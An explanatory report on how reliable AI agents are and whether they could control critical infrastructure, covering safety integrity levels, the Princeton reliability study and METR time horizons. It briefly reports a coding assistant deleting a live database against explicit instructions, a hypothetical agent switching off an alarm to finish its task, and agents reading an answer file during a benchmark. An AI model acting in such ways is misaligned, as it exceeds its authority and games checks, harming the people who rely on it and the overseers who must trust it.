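# AI Reliability and the Automation of Critical Infrastructure

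## What is critical infrastructure, and how reliable must its controls be?

Critical infrastructure is the equipment, buildings and computer systems behind the services that a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, drinking water and transport. Automatic controls have run much of it for decades, and engineering standards set numerical limits on how often those controls may fail in a way that hurts people. Artificial intelligence is now entering the same plants and control rooms. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), describes AI as becoming essential to managing the US power grid, transport safety and communications networks. The paper contrasts a model failure at a bank, which may send a customer a needless fraud alert, with the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility, which may cut off power or water.

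How much of this control AI could take over depends partly on how often it makes mistakes. AI systems can do far harder tasks than they could two years ago, but Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, found only small gains in their reliability. Infrastructure engineers and AI researchers also measure reliability in different units, so figures from one field can't be applied directly to the other.

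### What counts as critical infrastructure

In a law passed shortly after the September 11, 2001 attacks, Congress defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. This definition was hard to turn into a list. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the national database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. Definitions elsewhere are similar. Fraunhofer's *Critical Infrastructure*, a collection of definitions, includes one from the Tallinn Manual, a NATO-linked handbook on the law of cyber operations, that also counts harm to the environment.

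The US government now recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Private companies own much of the infrastructure in them, so companies will often decide whether to hand a control over to AI. Policy has also partly shifted from protecting listed assets to keeping services going when some assets fail. The focus on services is probably more useful for AI, because a bad command can stop the water supply without damaging any pumps or cables.

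Failures also spread from one sector to the next. The US standards agency NIST gives an example that starts with a seemingly minor fault, the failure of a microwave link that grid operators use to monitor and command remote equipment. Without the link, a large generating unit may have to go offline. A substation then loses power, supply and demand fall out of balance, and the blackout spreads across the grid to the water works, refineries and pipelines that depend on it.

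### Operational technology and the Purdue model

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment. Its basic unit is the control loop. A sensor takes a measurement, a controller compares it with a target (the "set point") and works out a correction, and an actuator such as a valve, breaker or motor carries out the correction.

A water works, for example, adds chlorine to kill microbes. Too little lets pathogens through, and too much is harmful. A sensor measures the chlorine level, a controller compares it with a set point of, say, 0.8 milligrams per litre, and the dosing pump speeds up or slows down. This is a closed loop because each correction changes the next reading. In an open loop the pump would run at a fixed setting, and in manual mode a person would adjust it. According to NIST, cycle times for such loops range from milliseconds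 to minutes.

Engineers commonly sort the equipment around these loops into the levels of the Purdue model, which runs from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries, lists typical uses of AI at each level. At the water works they would look roughly like this:

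- **Level 0, field devices.** The chlorine sensor and the dosing pump sit here. They supply the data on which engineers train models.
- **Level 1, local controllers.** A programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer, runs the chlorine loop. Some modern ones also run a lightweight model that flags odd readings or helps to hold a known safe state.
- **Level 2, local supervision.** Operators watch the process on a screen, receive alarms and change the set point. A model may look for early signs of equipment trouble and warn them.
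- **Level 3, the whole site.** A database called a historian stores years of readings. Models use it to predict when the pump will need maintenance, or to recommend settings to the operators.
- **Levels 4 and 5, business networks.** Staff order chlorine, plan budgets and send bills. A large language model (LLM), which generates text, plans or code from written instructions, might summarise the month's data for them.

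The level at which an error enters affects how long people have to notice it. If an LLM misreads the monthly summary, the works may order too little chlorine, but staff have days to find the mistake. A wrong set point at level 2 goes straight to the controller, which holds the water at the wrong dose because it cannot detect that the target is wrong.

### Which AI, and with how much authority

"AI in critical infrastructure" can refer to very different kinds of software. CISA's definition is broad enough to include ladder logic, the rule-based programs that have run industrial controllers for decades. Machine learning is a narrower category, covering models that learn patterns from data. The predictive models at levels 0 to 3 mostly take a fixed set of sensor readings and return a number or a category, such as the probability that a pump will fail within 30 days. Operators can then check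 that prediction against whether the pump fails.

LLMs are also machine learning, but their inputs and outputs are open-ended, and developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. An AI agent also takes actions through software tools, and most agents now under discussion are built on LLMs. CISA places LLMs mainly at levels 4 and 5, and advises against letting them make safety decisions in OT. The record of predictive models is therefore weak evidence about LLM-based agents, and vice versa, whether that record is good results in a grid control room or an agent's erratic results on office tasks.

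How much authority the software has is separate from the type of model it uses, so an LLM might only advise while a small predictive model acts alone. Suppose software at the water works calculates that the set point should rise from 0.8 to 1.0. If it only advises, an operator decides whether to type in the new value. If it acts with approval, it prepares the command and waits for the operator to confirm it. If it acts alone, it writes the new value to the controller, and the operator finds out afterwards or never. CISA recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and because AI may respond too slowly for some control loops.

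Engineers treat human operators as a fairly weak safeguard. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, cites a typical assumption that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly one time in ten when action is needed, and it considers one in a hundred about the best that exceptional care can achieve. These figures are for operators responding to alarms and similar demands, so they don't apply exactly to someone approving an AI's proposals. But they suggest that human approval won't make an unreliable system highly reliable.

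### Capability, reliability, availability and safety

Capability and reliability are easy to confuse. Capability is what a system can do at its best or on average, and AI developers usually report it as the share of tasks solved. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably the system does what it can do. An agent that diagnoses a rare pump fault on Monday and misses the same fault from the same readings on Tuesday is capable but unreliable.

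Availability is readiness to work when needed. A controller that shuts down at the slightest sign of a problem may never give a wrong dose, but it will often be out of service. CISA and the engineering standards use "safety" to mean physical safety, or whether the system can harm people or property. A control loop can be consistent and still dangerous, for example if its sensor is badly calibrated and always reads half the true chlorine level.

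Safety engineers therefore separate dangerous failures from other failures. Besides the ordinary control loop, the works might have a trip, a separate protective device that stops the dosing pump when chlorine passes a hard limit. Stopping the pump for no reason would be a nuisance, but failing to stop it when chlorine passes the limit would be a dangerous failure.

However, the distinction depends on the hazard. A pump that stops needlessly doesn't cause an overdose, but untreated water may then reach homes unless the outflow also closes, and closing the outflow cuts off the supply. Being switched off is a fairly obvious safe state for many chemical processes, but a power grid, a hospital's water supply and an aircraft in flight have no such state.

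### How rarely a control may fail

The international standard IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions, such as stopping a pump if chlorine passes the limit. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with level 4 the strictest, and measures them on two scales. The table shows the standard's bands as reproduced in King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*. The last column converts the hourly rates into years of continuous operation.

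| SIL | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour | The hourly rate, as one dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

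A demand is an occasion on which the safety function has to act. An airbag is a low-demand device. It can go years without being needed, so its reliability is measured by the probability that it fails in a crash. Steering has to work all the time, so its reliability is better measured by the rate of failures per hour. The standard uses the hourly rate for any safety function needed more than once a year.

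Mixing up the scales can give nonsense. King, a hazard specialist at ABB Consulting, takes a safety function that fails dangerously once in 25 years (0.04 times a year) and that staff test once a year. A hidden failure lasts half a year on average before a test reveals it, so the chance that the function is out of order at any given moment is about half of 0.04, or 0.02. With one demand every ten years, an accident should happen about 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 times a year, or once in 500 years. With 100 demands a year, the same multiplication gives two accidents a year, which cannot be right, because the function itself fails only once in 25 years. King's corrected formula is

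H = λ(1 − e^(−DT/2)),

where H is the accident rate, λ the function's dangerous failure rate, D the demand rate and T the time between tests. When demands are rare, H is close to the simple product. When they are frequent, H levels off at λ, since almost any failure soon meets a demand.

The standard's hourly scale applies to an AI that adjusts equipment all day. On that scale, designers may not assume that a control system not built as a safety system fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about once in 11 years. HSE explains that if a lower rate is needed to show that the risk is tolerable, the control system is safety-related. A utility could therefore install an AI controller without counting on it to do better than this limit, provided that separate protection reduces the risk enough. If the utility does rely on the AI for a lower failure rate, the standard's requirements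 apply to the AI, and they cover how engineers develop and check the software as well as how often it fails.

Aviation's strictest limit is similar. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, limits catastrophic failure conditions, which would kill several people and usually destroy the airplane, to an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. This is the source of the familiar "one in a billion" figure. For less severe conditions, the limits are about 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) and 10⁻⁵ (major).

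The one-in-a-billion figure comes from rough estimates that British regulators made in the 1960s while working on Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all systems together. Checking every hazard against a shared limit was impractical, so they assumed that an airplane has at most 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, giving 10⁻⁹ each. The figure applies to each failure condition separately, and the FAA notes that it is not a goal for the accident rate.

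A low failure rate is also not enough without a suitable design. Designers must assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and ensure that the failure would not be catastrophic. An AI controller that could bring down the airplane with one wrong output would normally violate this rule, whatever its measured error rate.

### From a success rate to a dangerous failure rate

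AI evaluations mostly report the share of tasks that a system gets right. Suppose the water works lets an AI agent manage its set points, and the agent makes 200 control decisions a day, or 73,000 a year. At a 99% success rate, 730 of those decisions fail each year. At 99.9%, 73 fail, and at 99.99%, about 7 fail.

Most of these failures would probably do little harm. The agent might send a command in the wrong format, which the controller would reject, or raise the dose slightly and unnecessarily. If it set the dose too low for ten minutes, the water already in the storage tank would dilute the underdosed water. A large overdose would set off the trip. The dangerous failures are the ones that get past all these safeguards. For example, the agent might lower the chlorine target just as dirty river water comes in, and keep it low enough to cause harm but not low enough to raise an alarm.

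What share of failures is dangerous makes an enormous difference. Take the agent with 99.99% success, which fails 7.3 times a year. If one failure in ten is dangerous, it has a dangerous failure about every 16 months, which is roughly eight times too often for even the loosest edge of SIL 1. At one in a hundred, the rate is 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, inside the SIL 1 band. At one in a thousand, it falls in the SIL 2 band. The success rate is the same in all three cases. An agent with only 99% success would even be the safer choice if one in 100,000 of its failures were dangerous, against one in a hundred for its rival. (Landing in a band numerically does not earn a system that integrity level, which also depends on how its makers built and verified it.)

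Frequent errors are a problem even when the trip catches them. If one failure in ten pushed chlorine past the hard limit, the agent with 99% success would place 73 demands a year on the trip. A trip that engineers had expected to face at most one demand a year would then belong on the hourly scale, and by King's formula nearly every dangerous failure of the trip would lead to an accident. For this reason, HSE wants designers to consider how ordinary controls fail, even when those controls have no safety role.

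Dangerous actions can also go uncounted in a success rate. An agent may complete its task of returning chlorine to the target level, but only after switching off an alarm that got in the way. Rabanser and colleagues score violations of this general kind separately from task success. They also leave them out of their overall reliability average, because averaging a rare disaster with many harmless runs would obscure it.

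The average success rate is least informative about emergencies. Suppose the agent gets every routine decision of the year right but fails in the one real emergency. Its success rate is 72,999 out of 73,000, or 99.9986%. The low-demand scale counts only the occasions when the safety function had to act, so on that scale the agent failed on its only demand.

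## How much more reliable have AI agents become?

A success rate leaves out much of what an operator needs to know about an AI agent. New York City's chatbot for businesses gave different wrong answers to ten journalists who asked it the same question. In July 2025, a coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database despite explicit instructions not to. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University start from failures like these and try to measure the properties behind them.

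Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. Over that period, accuracy, the share of tasks solved, rose steeply, but reliability, which they score from 0 to 1, rose much less. In a summary for ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, they conclude that the models "have become only slightly more reliable".

None of the tasks involved physical equipment. The agents did web research and handled airline bookings.

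### How the study worked

The tasks came from two existing benchmarks. GAIA supplied 165 questions with short factual answers, which an agent finds by browsing the web, reading files or writing code. People typically answer more than 90% of them correctly. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer service representative, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. It succeeds only if the database ends up in exactly the right state. The researchers used 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because another team had found errors in the other 24.

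Each agent was a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and returns their results. The researchers ran every task five times. Where a model allowed it, they turned off deliberate randomness by setting the temperature to zero, but results still varied from run to run.

The researchers then made the conditions harder. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrote each instruction in five ways, imitating hurried users who make typos and abbreviate. Each tool call had a 20% chance of a simulated fault, such as a timeout or a server error. In another test, the researchers renamed data fields and changed formats, such as 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for broken rules.

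In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they settled the list of metrics before running any experiments. This makes it less likely that they picked metrics to fit a conclusion, though they later corrected one of the formulas.

### The twelve metrics

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
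| | Trajectory (distribution) | Whether the runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Trajectory (sequence) | Whether the runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resource | How steady cost, time and tool use are |
| Robustness | Fault | Share of normal accuracy that remains when tools fail |
| | Environment | Share that remains when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| | Prompt | Share that remains when the instructions have new wording |
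| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they do occur |

Outcome consistency for a single task is

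C = (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeed. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five agree, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two.

Suppose two agents both have 80% accuracy. The steady agent always solves the same 80% of tasks and fails the rest, while the erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving each task on any attempt.

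| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| pass@5 (at least one of five attempts succeeds) | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| pass^5 (all five attempts succeed) | 0.80 | 0.33 |

The last two figures for the erratic agent are 1 − 0.2⁵ and 0.8⁵, assuming an 80% chance of success on each attempt. A programmer who can test five attempts and keep one that works would prefer the erratic agent. A water utility can't test five chlorine doses on the public, so it would do better with the steady agent, because its staff could learn which fifth of the jobs the agent fails and do those themselves.

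Calibration compares confidence with results. The researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence (c) and the actual success rate (y), and weight each gap by the bin's share of all answers (n/N):

Calibration = 1 − Σ (n/N) × |y − c|.

An agent that always states 90% confidence and is right 55% of the time has a gap of 0.35, so it scores 0.65.

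Discrimination is about telling good answers from bad ones. It takes every possible pair of one success and one failure:

Discrimination = (pairs in which the success had the higher confidence) / (all pairs).

Random confidence ratings score about 0.5 on discrimination. An agent can be perfectly calibrated and still have no discrimination. If it succeeds on 80% of its tasks and states 80% confidence every time, its operators know that one task in five fails, but they can't tell which one from the ratings.

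The Brier score combines the two. It is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is now the confidence in a single answer and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

### The overall score

Overall reliability is a plain average:

Reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3.

Robustness is the mean of its three metrics. Consistency is the mean of outcome, resource and trajectory consistency, with the two trajectory metrics counting as one. Predictability is the Brier score.

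The researchers keep safety separate so that this average can't hide a rare disaster. They score it as 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity score), which subtracts from 1 the chance of a violation times its average severity. But this score is still an average. A high-severity violation has a weight of 1.0 and a low-severity one 0.25, so one deleted database counts as much as four minor slips. That range of weights is far too narrow for a power grid or a water works, where the worst outcome may be thousands of times worse than the mildest.

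Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a set period under set conditions. A reliability score of 0.85 isn't this probability, so it doesn't mean that an agent works 85% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet apply the engineering definition to LLM agents in general, because there is no agreement on what counts as a failure, which tasks an agent will meet or what conditions it will work under. A utility could probably specify all three for a chlorine controller, which has a much narrower job than an agent that browses the web, and would then want a failure rate instead of a score like this one.

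### How fast accuracy and reliability rose

The researchers publish their scores online in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. In late November 2026 it still listed the same 15 agents, none newer than Gemini 3.5 Flash from May. The table shows six of them.

| Model and release | GAIA accuracy | GAIA reliability | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 12.9% | 0.69 | 20.5% | 0.70 |
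| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 52.5% | 0.78 | 71.8% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, April 2025 | 46.7% | 0.74 | 59.0% | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 76.2% | 0.82 | 82.1% | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 62.8% | 0.79 | 79.5% | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.84 | 80.8% | 0.86 |

From the oldest model to the newest, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points a year on GAIA and 28 on τ-bench, while reliability rose by about 0.07 a year on both. Those two models come from different companies, so it is fairer to compare successive models from one company. Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google shows that between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, GAIA accuracy rose by 26 points a year and reliability by about 0.04. On τ-bench, accuracy rose by 11 points a year and reliability by just over 0.05. Reliability rose faster in Google's cheaper Flash models, by about 0.09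 a year on GAIA and 0.13 on τ-bench.

Across all 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found moderate reliability gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. They suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools and rules makes steady behaviour easier, while an agent on the open web can go wrong in many more ways. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, according to Princeton University. The GAIA trend is also flat because some weak agents already scored well on reliability. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, an agent that solved only 25.7% of tasks has a reliability of 0.82, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 76.2%.

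The difference between the two benchmarks reversed between versions of the study. In the first version, from February 2026, reliability improved half as fast as accuracy on GAIA and one-seventh as fast on τ-bench (Fortune, 2026), so GAIA looked better. In the final version GAIA looked worse, after the researchers had added newer models, corrected the consistency formula and repaired the GAIA scaffold. It would be unwise to conclude much from the difference until someone repeats the study with more benchmarks.

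### Which parts of reliability improved

Calibration improved a lot. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.33 for calibration on τ-bench, according to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 0.73 in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and four months later its successor, GPT-5.5, scored 0.89 in Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Earlier models were mostly overconfident. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

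Discrimination generally rose on τ-bench, for example from 0.57 for GPT-5.2 to 0.72 for GPT-5.5, but it stagnated or fell on GAIA. On GAIA, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was better than Gemini 2.5 Flash at estimating how often it would be right (calibration rose from 0.63 to 0.79) but worse at identifying which of its answers were wrong (discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57, not far above chance).

Even on τ-bench, the improvement had little practical value. Rabanser and colleagues tested whether agents would be more accurate if they skipped the tasks they were least confident about. Most models would have gained no more than by skipping tasks at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Most of these models' confidence ratings would therefore have been little help to a utility that wanted its agent to hand doubtful cases to a person.

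Outcome consistency remained a weak point. In the Princeton University tracker, it ranged from 0.55 to 0.87 when averaged over both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that larger models vary more between runs because they can find more ways to solve a task. Across runs, agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.82 for its mix of actions and 0.61 for their order. A different order may be harmless in web research, but closing a valve before stopping the pump can damage the pump.

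Most agents had robustness scores near the maximum for faults and format changes. But the fault test was milder than it sounds. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail about one time in ten, so only around 2% of calls return an error to the agent.

Agents had more trouble with reworded instructions. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA kept only 77% of its normal accuracy when the instructions were reworded. On τ-bench, most of the recent models handled rewording well, perhaps because only a few actions are valid there even if a model misreads the request.

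Agents also broke far fewer rules. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku completed 36% of its tasks without a violation, and GPT-5.5 completed 94%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but this doesn't fit well with GPT-5.5's harm severity score of 0.40, which means that its tasks with violations had an average severity weight of 0.60. A medium violation has a weight of 0.5.

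On GAIA's harder levels, agents' costs varied more between runs, and their confidence ratings were a little less accurate and less informative.

### Does the finding hold up?

Two benchmarks are weak evidence for a claim about AI agents in general. With 26 tasks, each task accounts for almost four percentage points of τ-bench accuracy. An agent with 80% accuracy fails only about five of those tasks in one pass, so its discrimination score depends on very few distinct failures. Small differences between models are probably not meaningful.

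Errors in a benchmark can also affect measured reliability more than a new generation of models does. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a reliability of 0.74 on the original 50 τ-bench tasks and 0.81 on the 26 verified tasks. Most of the increase came from predictability, since an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro, added only another 0.05.

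Rabanser and colleagues used a single scaffold for each benchmark and acknowledge that another could give quite different results. The GAIA scaffold had serious defects in the earlier version. Agents could open a file that contained the correct answers, and many went straight to websites that host the answers. A missing software component also made agents fail every task with an Excel file, and failing a task every time counts as perfect consistency. The researchers fixed these problems for the final version.

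The study's reliance on GPT-4o is another weakness. GPT-4o judged the safety of much newer models, and the researchers list human checks on its verdicts as future work. It also reworded instructions, and may sometimes have changed the task in doing so. In one example in the paper, an instruction about three checked bags becomes one about three bags in total. That example comes from a different style of rewording than the one in the main results, but similar errors there would make agents look more fragile than they are.

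The corrected formula changed the consistency scores considerably. The original gave a task zero unless all five runs agreed, so a four-to-one split scored no better than a three-to-two split. Under that formula, outcome consistency ranged from 30% to 75%. The new formula gives partial credit, but five runs are few for estimating a success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0 but would average 0.2, and the erratic agent with 80% accuracy should score 0.36 but would average 0.49. The published scores therefore tend to overstate how consistent agents are.

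Outcome consistency also depends on accuracy. An agent that solves almost nothing scores close to 1, because it nearly always fails. The score tends to fall as the agent's success rate rises towards 50%, and to rise again beyond that. For an agent with overall accuracy a, the lowest possible score is (2a − 1)², which occurs when its success rate is the same on every task. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash both scored 0.84 on GAIA, but the lowest possible score was 0.55 for Haiku and 0.34 for Flash, so Flash made some progress that the equal scores don't show.

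The same effect can also exaggerate progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.73 for outcome consistency on GAIA, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.83. One way to adjust for accuracy is to measure how far each score is from the lowest value possible at that model's accuracy, as a share of the distance from that value to 1. On that measure they scored 0.73 and 0.77, so more than half of the apparent gain came from higher accuracy.

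Predictability has a similar problem. An overconfident agent loses most of its Brier points on the tasks it fails, so solving more tasks raises its score even if its confidence ratings remain useless. An agent that stated 95% confidence on everything would score 0.28 with Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on τ-bench and 0.81 with GPT-5.5's. The models' actual scores were 0.38 and 0.84. Overall reliability rose by 0.18 between those two models, and predictability accounts for about 0.15 of that. Much of the measured gain in reliability on τ-bench may therefore be the gain in accuracy counted a second time.

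The weighting could instead understate the improvement. Fault and environment robustness make up two-ninths of the overall score, and most agents have little room left to improve on them. The score also excludes the large fall in rule-breaking. Outcome consistency, which a utility would probably care about most, makes up only one-ninth. Rabanser and colleagues accept that users should choose their own weights, since a brainstorming tool that always gave the same ideas would be useless.

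Comparing the raw slopes is also a little unfair because reliability started closer to its maximum. Claude 3 Haiku failed 87% of GAIA tasks but scored 0.69 on reliability, so reliability could rise by at most 0.31, while accuracy had 87 points to gain. The share of the remaining gap that each closed may be a better comparison. From Haiku to Gemini 3.5 Flash, accuracy on GAIA closed 76% of its gap and reliability closed 48%. On τ-bench, Google's Flash models closed about half of both gaps. Reliability still mostly lags on this scale, but by much less than in the raw slopes.

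"Slightly more reliable" is therefore a fair description of some comparisons but too harsh for others. There is firmer evidence that most of these agents still gave different results when they repeated a task, and that most were poor at telling which of their answers were wrong.

### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

An agent that solved every task would be perfectly consistent and could correctly report 100% confidence each time. One could argue that developers should just keep raising accuracy, because reliability would follow.

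In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only as accuracy approaches 100%. Current agents are far from that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as agents master the old ones. Until agents get there, two with the same accuracy can still differ as much as the steady and the erratic agent do. High accuracy on a benchmark also doesn't guarantee high accuracy when the wording or the conditions change.

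A utility needs an agent for a particular job, and that job doesn't get harder when researchers publish a new test. The argument that new benchmarks will always be harder therefore seems weak for infrastructure. If an agent became almost perfect at managing chlorine, its failures on research puzzles would hardly matter to the utility.

In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that accuracy would have to be almost perfect, somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%, before reliability stopped being an issue for autonomous work in high-stakes settings. They doubt that LLM-based agents are on track to get there. Even the top of that range may be too low for a plant. At 99.999% accuracy, the water works' agent, which makes 200 decisions a day, would still fail about once every 16 months. If every failure is dangerous, that is too often even for SIL 1.

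How soon agents might become highly reliable depends heavily on the assumed curve. Rabanser and colleagues note that a straight line through their February results reaches 100% reliability in three years. They don't expect progress to follow that line, because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before. From Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the gap between the GAIA reliability score and 1 shrank by about half in 26 months. At that pace, a tenfold cut would take around seven and a half years and raise the score from 0.84 to about 0.98. Both projections assume a constant pace, and neither includes any model released after May 2026.

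## Do other measurements also show slow progress?

The Princeton results come from two benchmarks and models released by May 2026. Other measurements are mixed. The length of task that AI can complete is growing very fast, which implies that agents make fewer errors per hour of work. Yet when researchers repeat easy questions, even the newest models make mistakes more often than an infrastructure engineer could accept. Most of these repeated tests were done at a single point in time, so they are better evidence that models are still unreliable than that progress is slow.

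### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photo that have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in families of four close variants. The original question in each family had to be solvable with common sense, and a wrong answer had to look absurd. At least one of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, also had to get the question wrong at least once in four tries.

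The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

Part of this drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time gets four independent answers all right only 89% of the time. The researchers also chose questions that recent models had failed, so the scores probably understate how models do on easy questions in general. The exam is also too new to show a trend. GPT-6.2 Astra came out months after the researchers had filtered the questions, but comparing it with the models used for filtering would exaggerate progress, since the questions were selected because those older models got them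 wrong.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. A utility could avoid many of these errors by feeding its AI numbers from sensors, but not if it wants the AI to read old dials through a camera.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key can hide models' real failures. If 3% of the answers are wrong, a perfect model scores about 97%, and researchers may dismiss another model's genuine mistakes as noise. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove errors and ambiguity, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks. The leading models of early 2025 still failed some elementary maths word problems in these revised benchmarks. Some of these failures were on kinds of problem that models consistently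 struggled with. Current models are far more capable, so the study is weak evidence about today's error rates.

### Time horizons

The strongest evidence of fast progress comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long skilled people take to do it. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve of success against human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent can work alone for eight hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

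Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) found the same long-run pace with a larger set of tasks. Growth has since sped up, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and they found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

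The exact lengths are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's task set had too few very long tasks for a precise estimate, and by May 2026 METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable. The November report uses longer tasks, which should help. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a horizon reported as 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the rate of progress on these tasks seems much more certain than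 the horizon lengths.

A bigger concern is that the tasks may not resemble real work, because they are self-contained and software can check most of the answers. METR's November report also included tasks that need judgment, and models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

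Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons are far shorter on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Naam estimates that the best models in September had a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times the horizon implied by OpenAI's own figures (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one implied by Google's (about 9 minutes). But Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a general index of AI capability, and it looks too high. METR's own 27 hours is for 50% success, and its 80% horizons have usually been four to six times shorter, which suggests a horizon of roughly 4.5 to 7 hours. That is still about 20 to 35 times OpenAI's figure, though some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone.

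### The constant-failure-rate model

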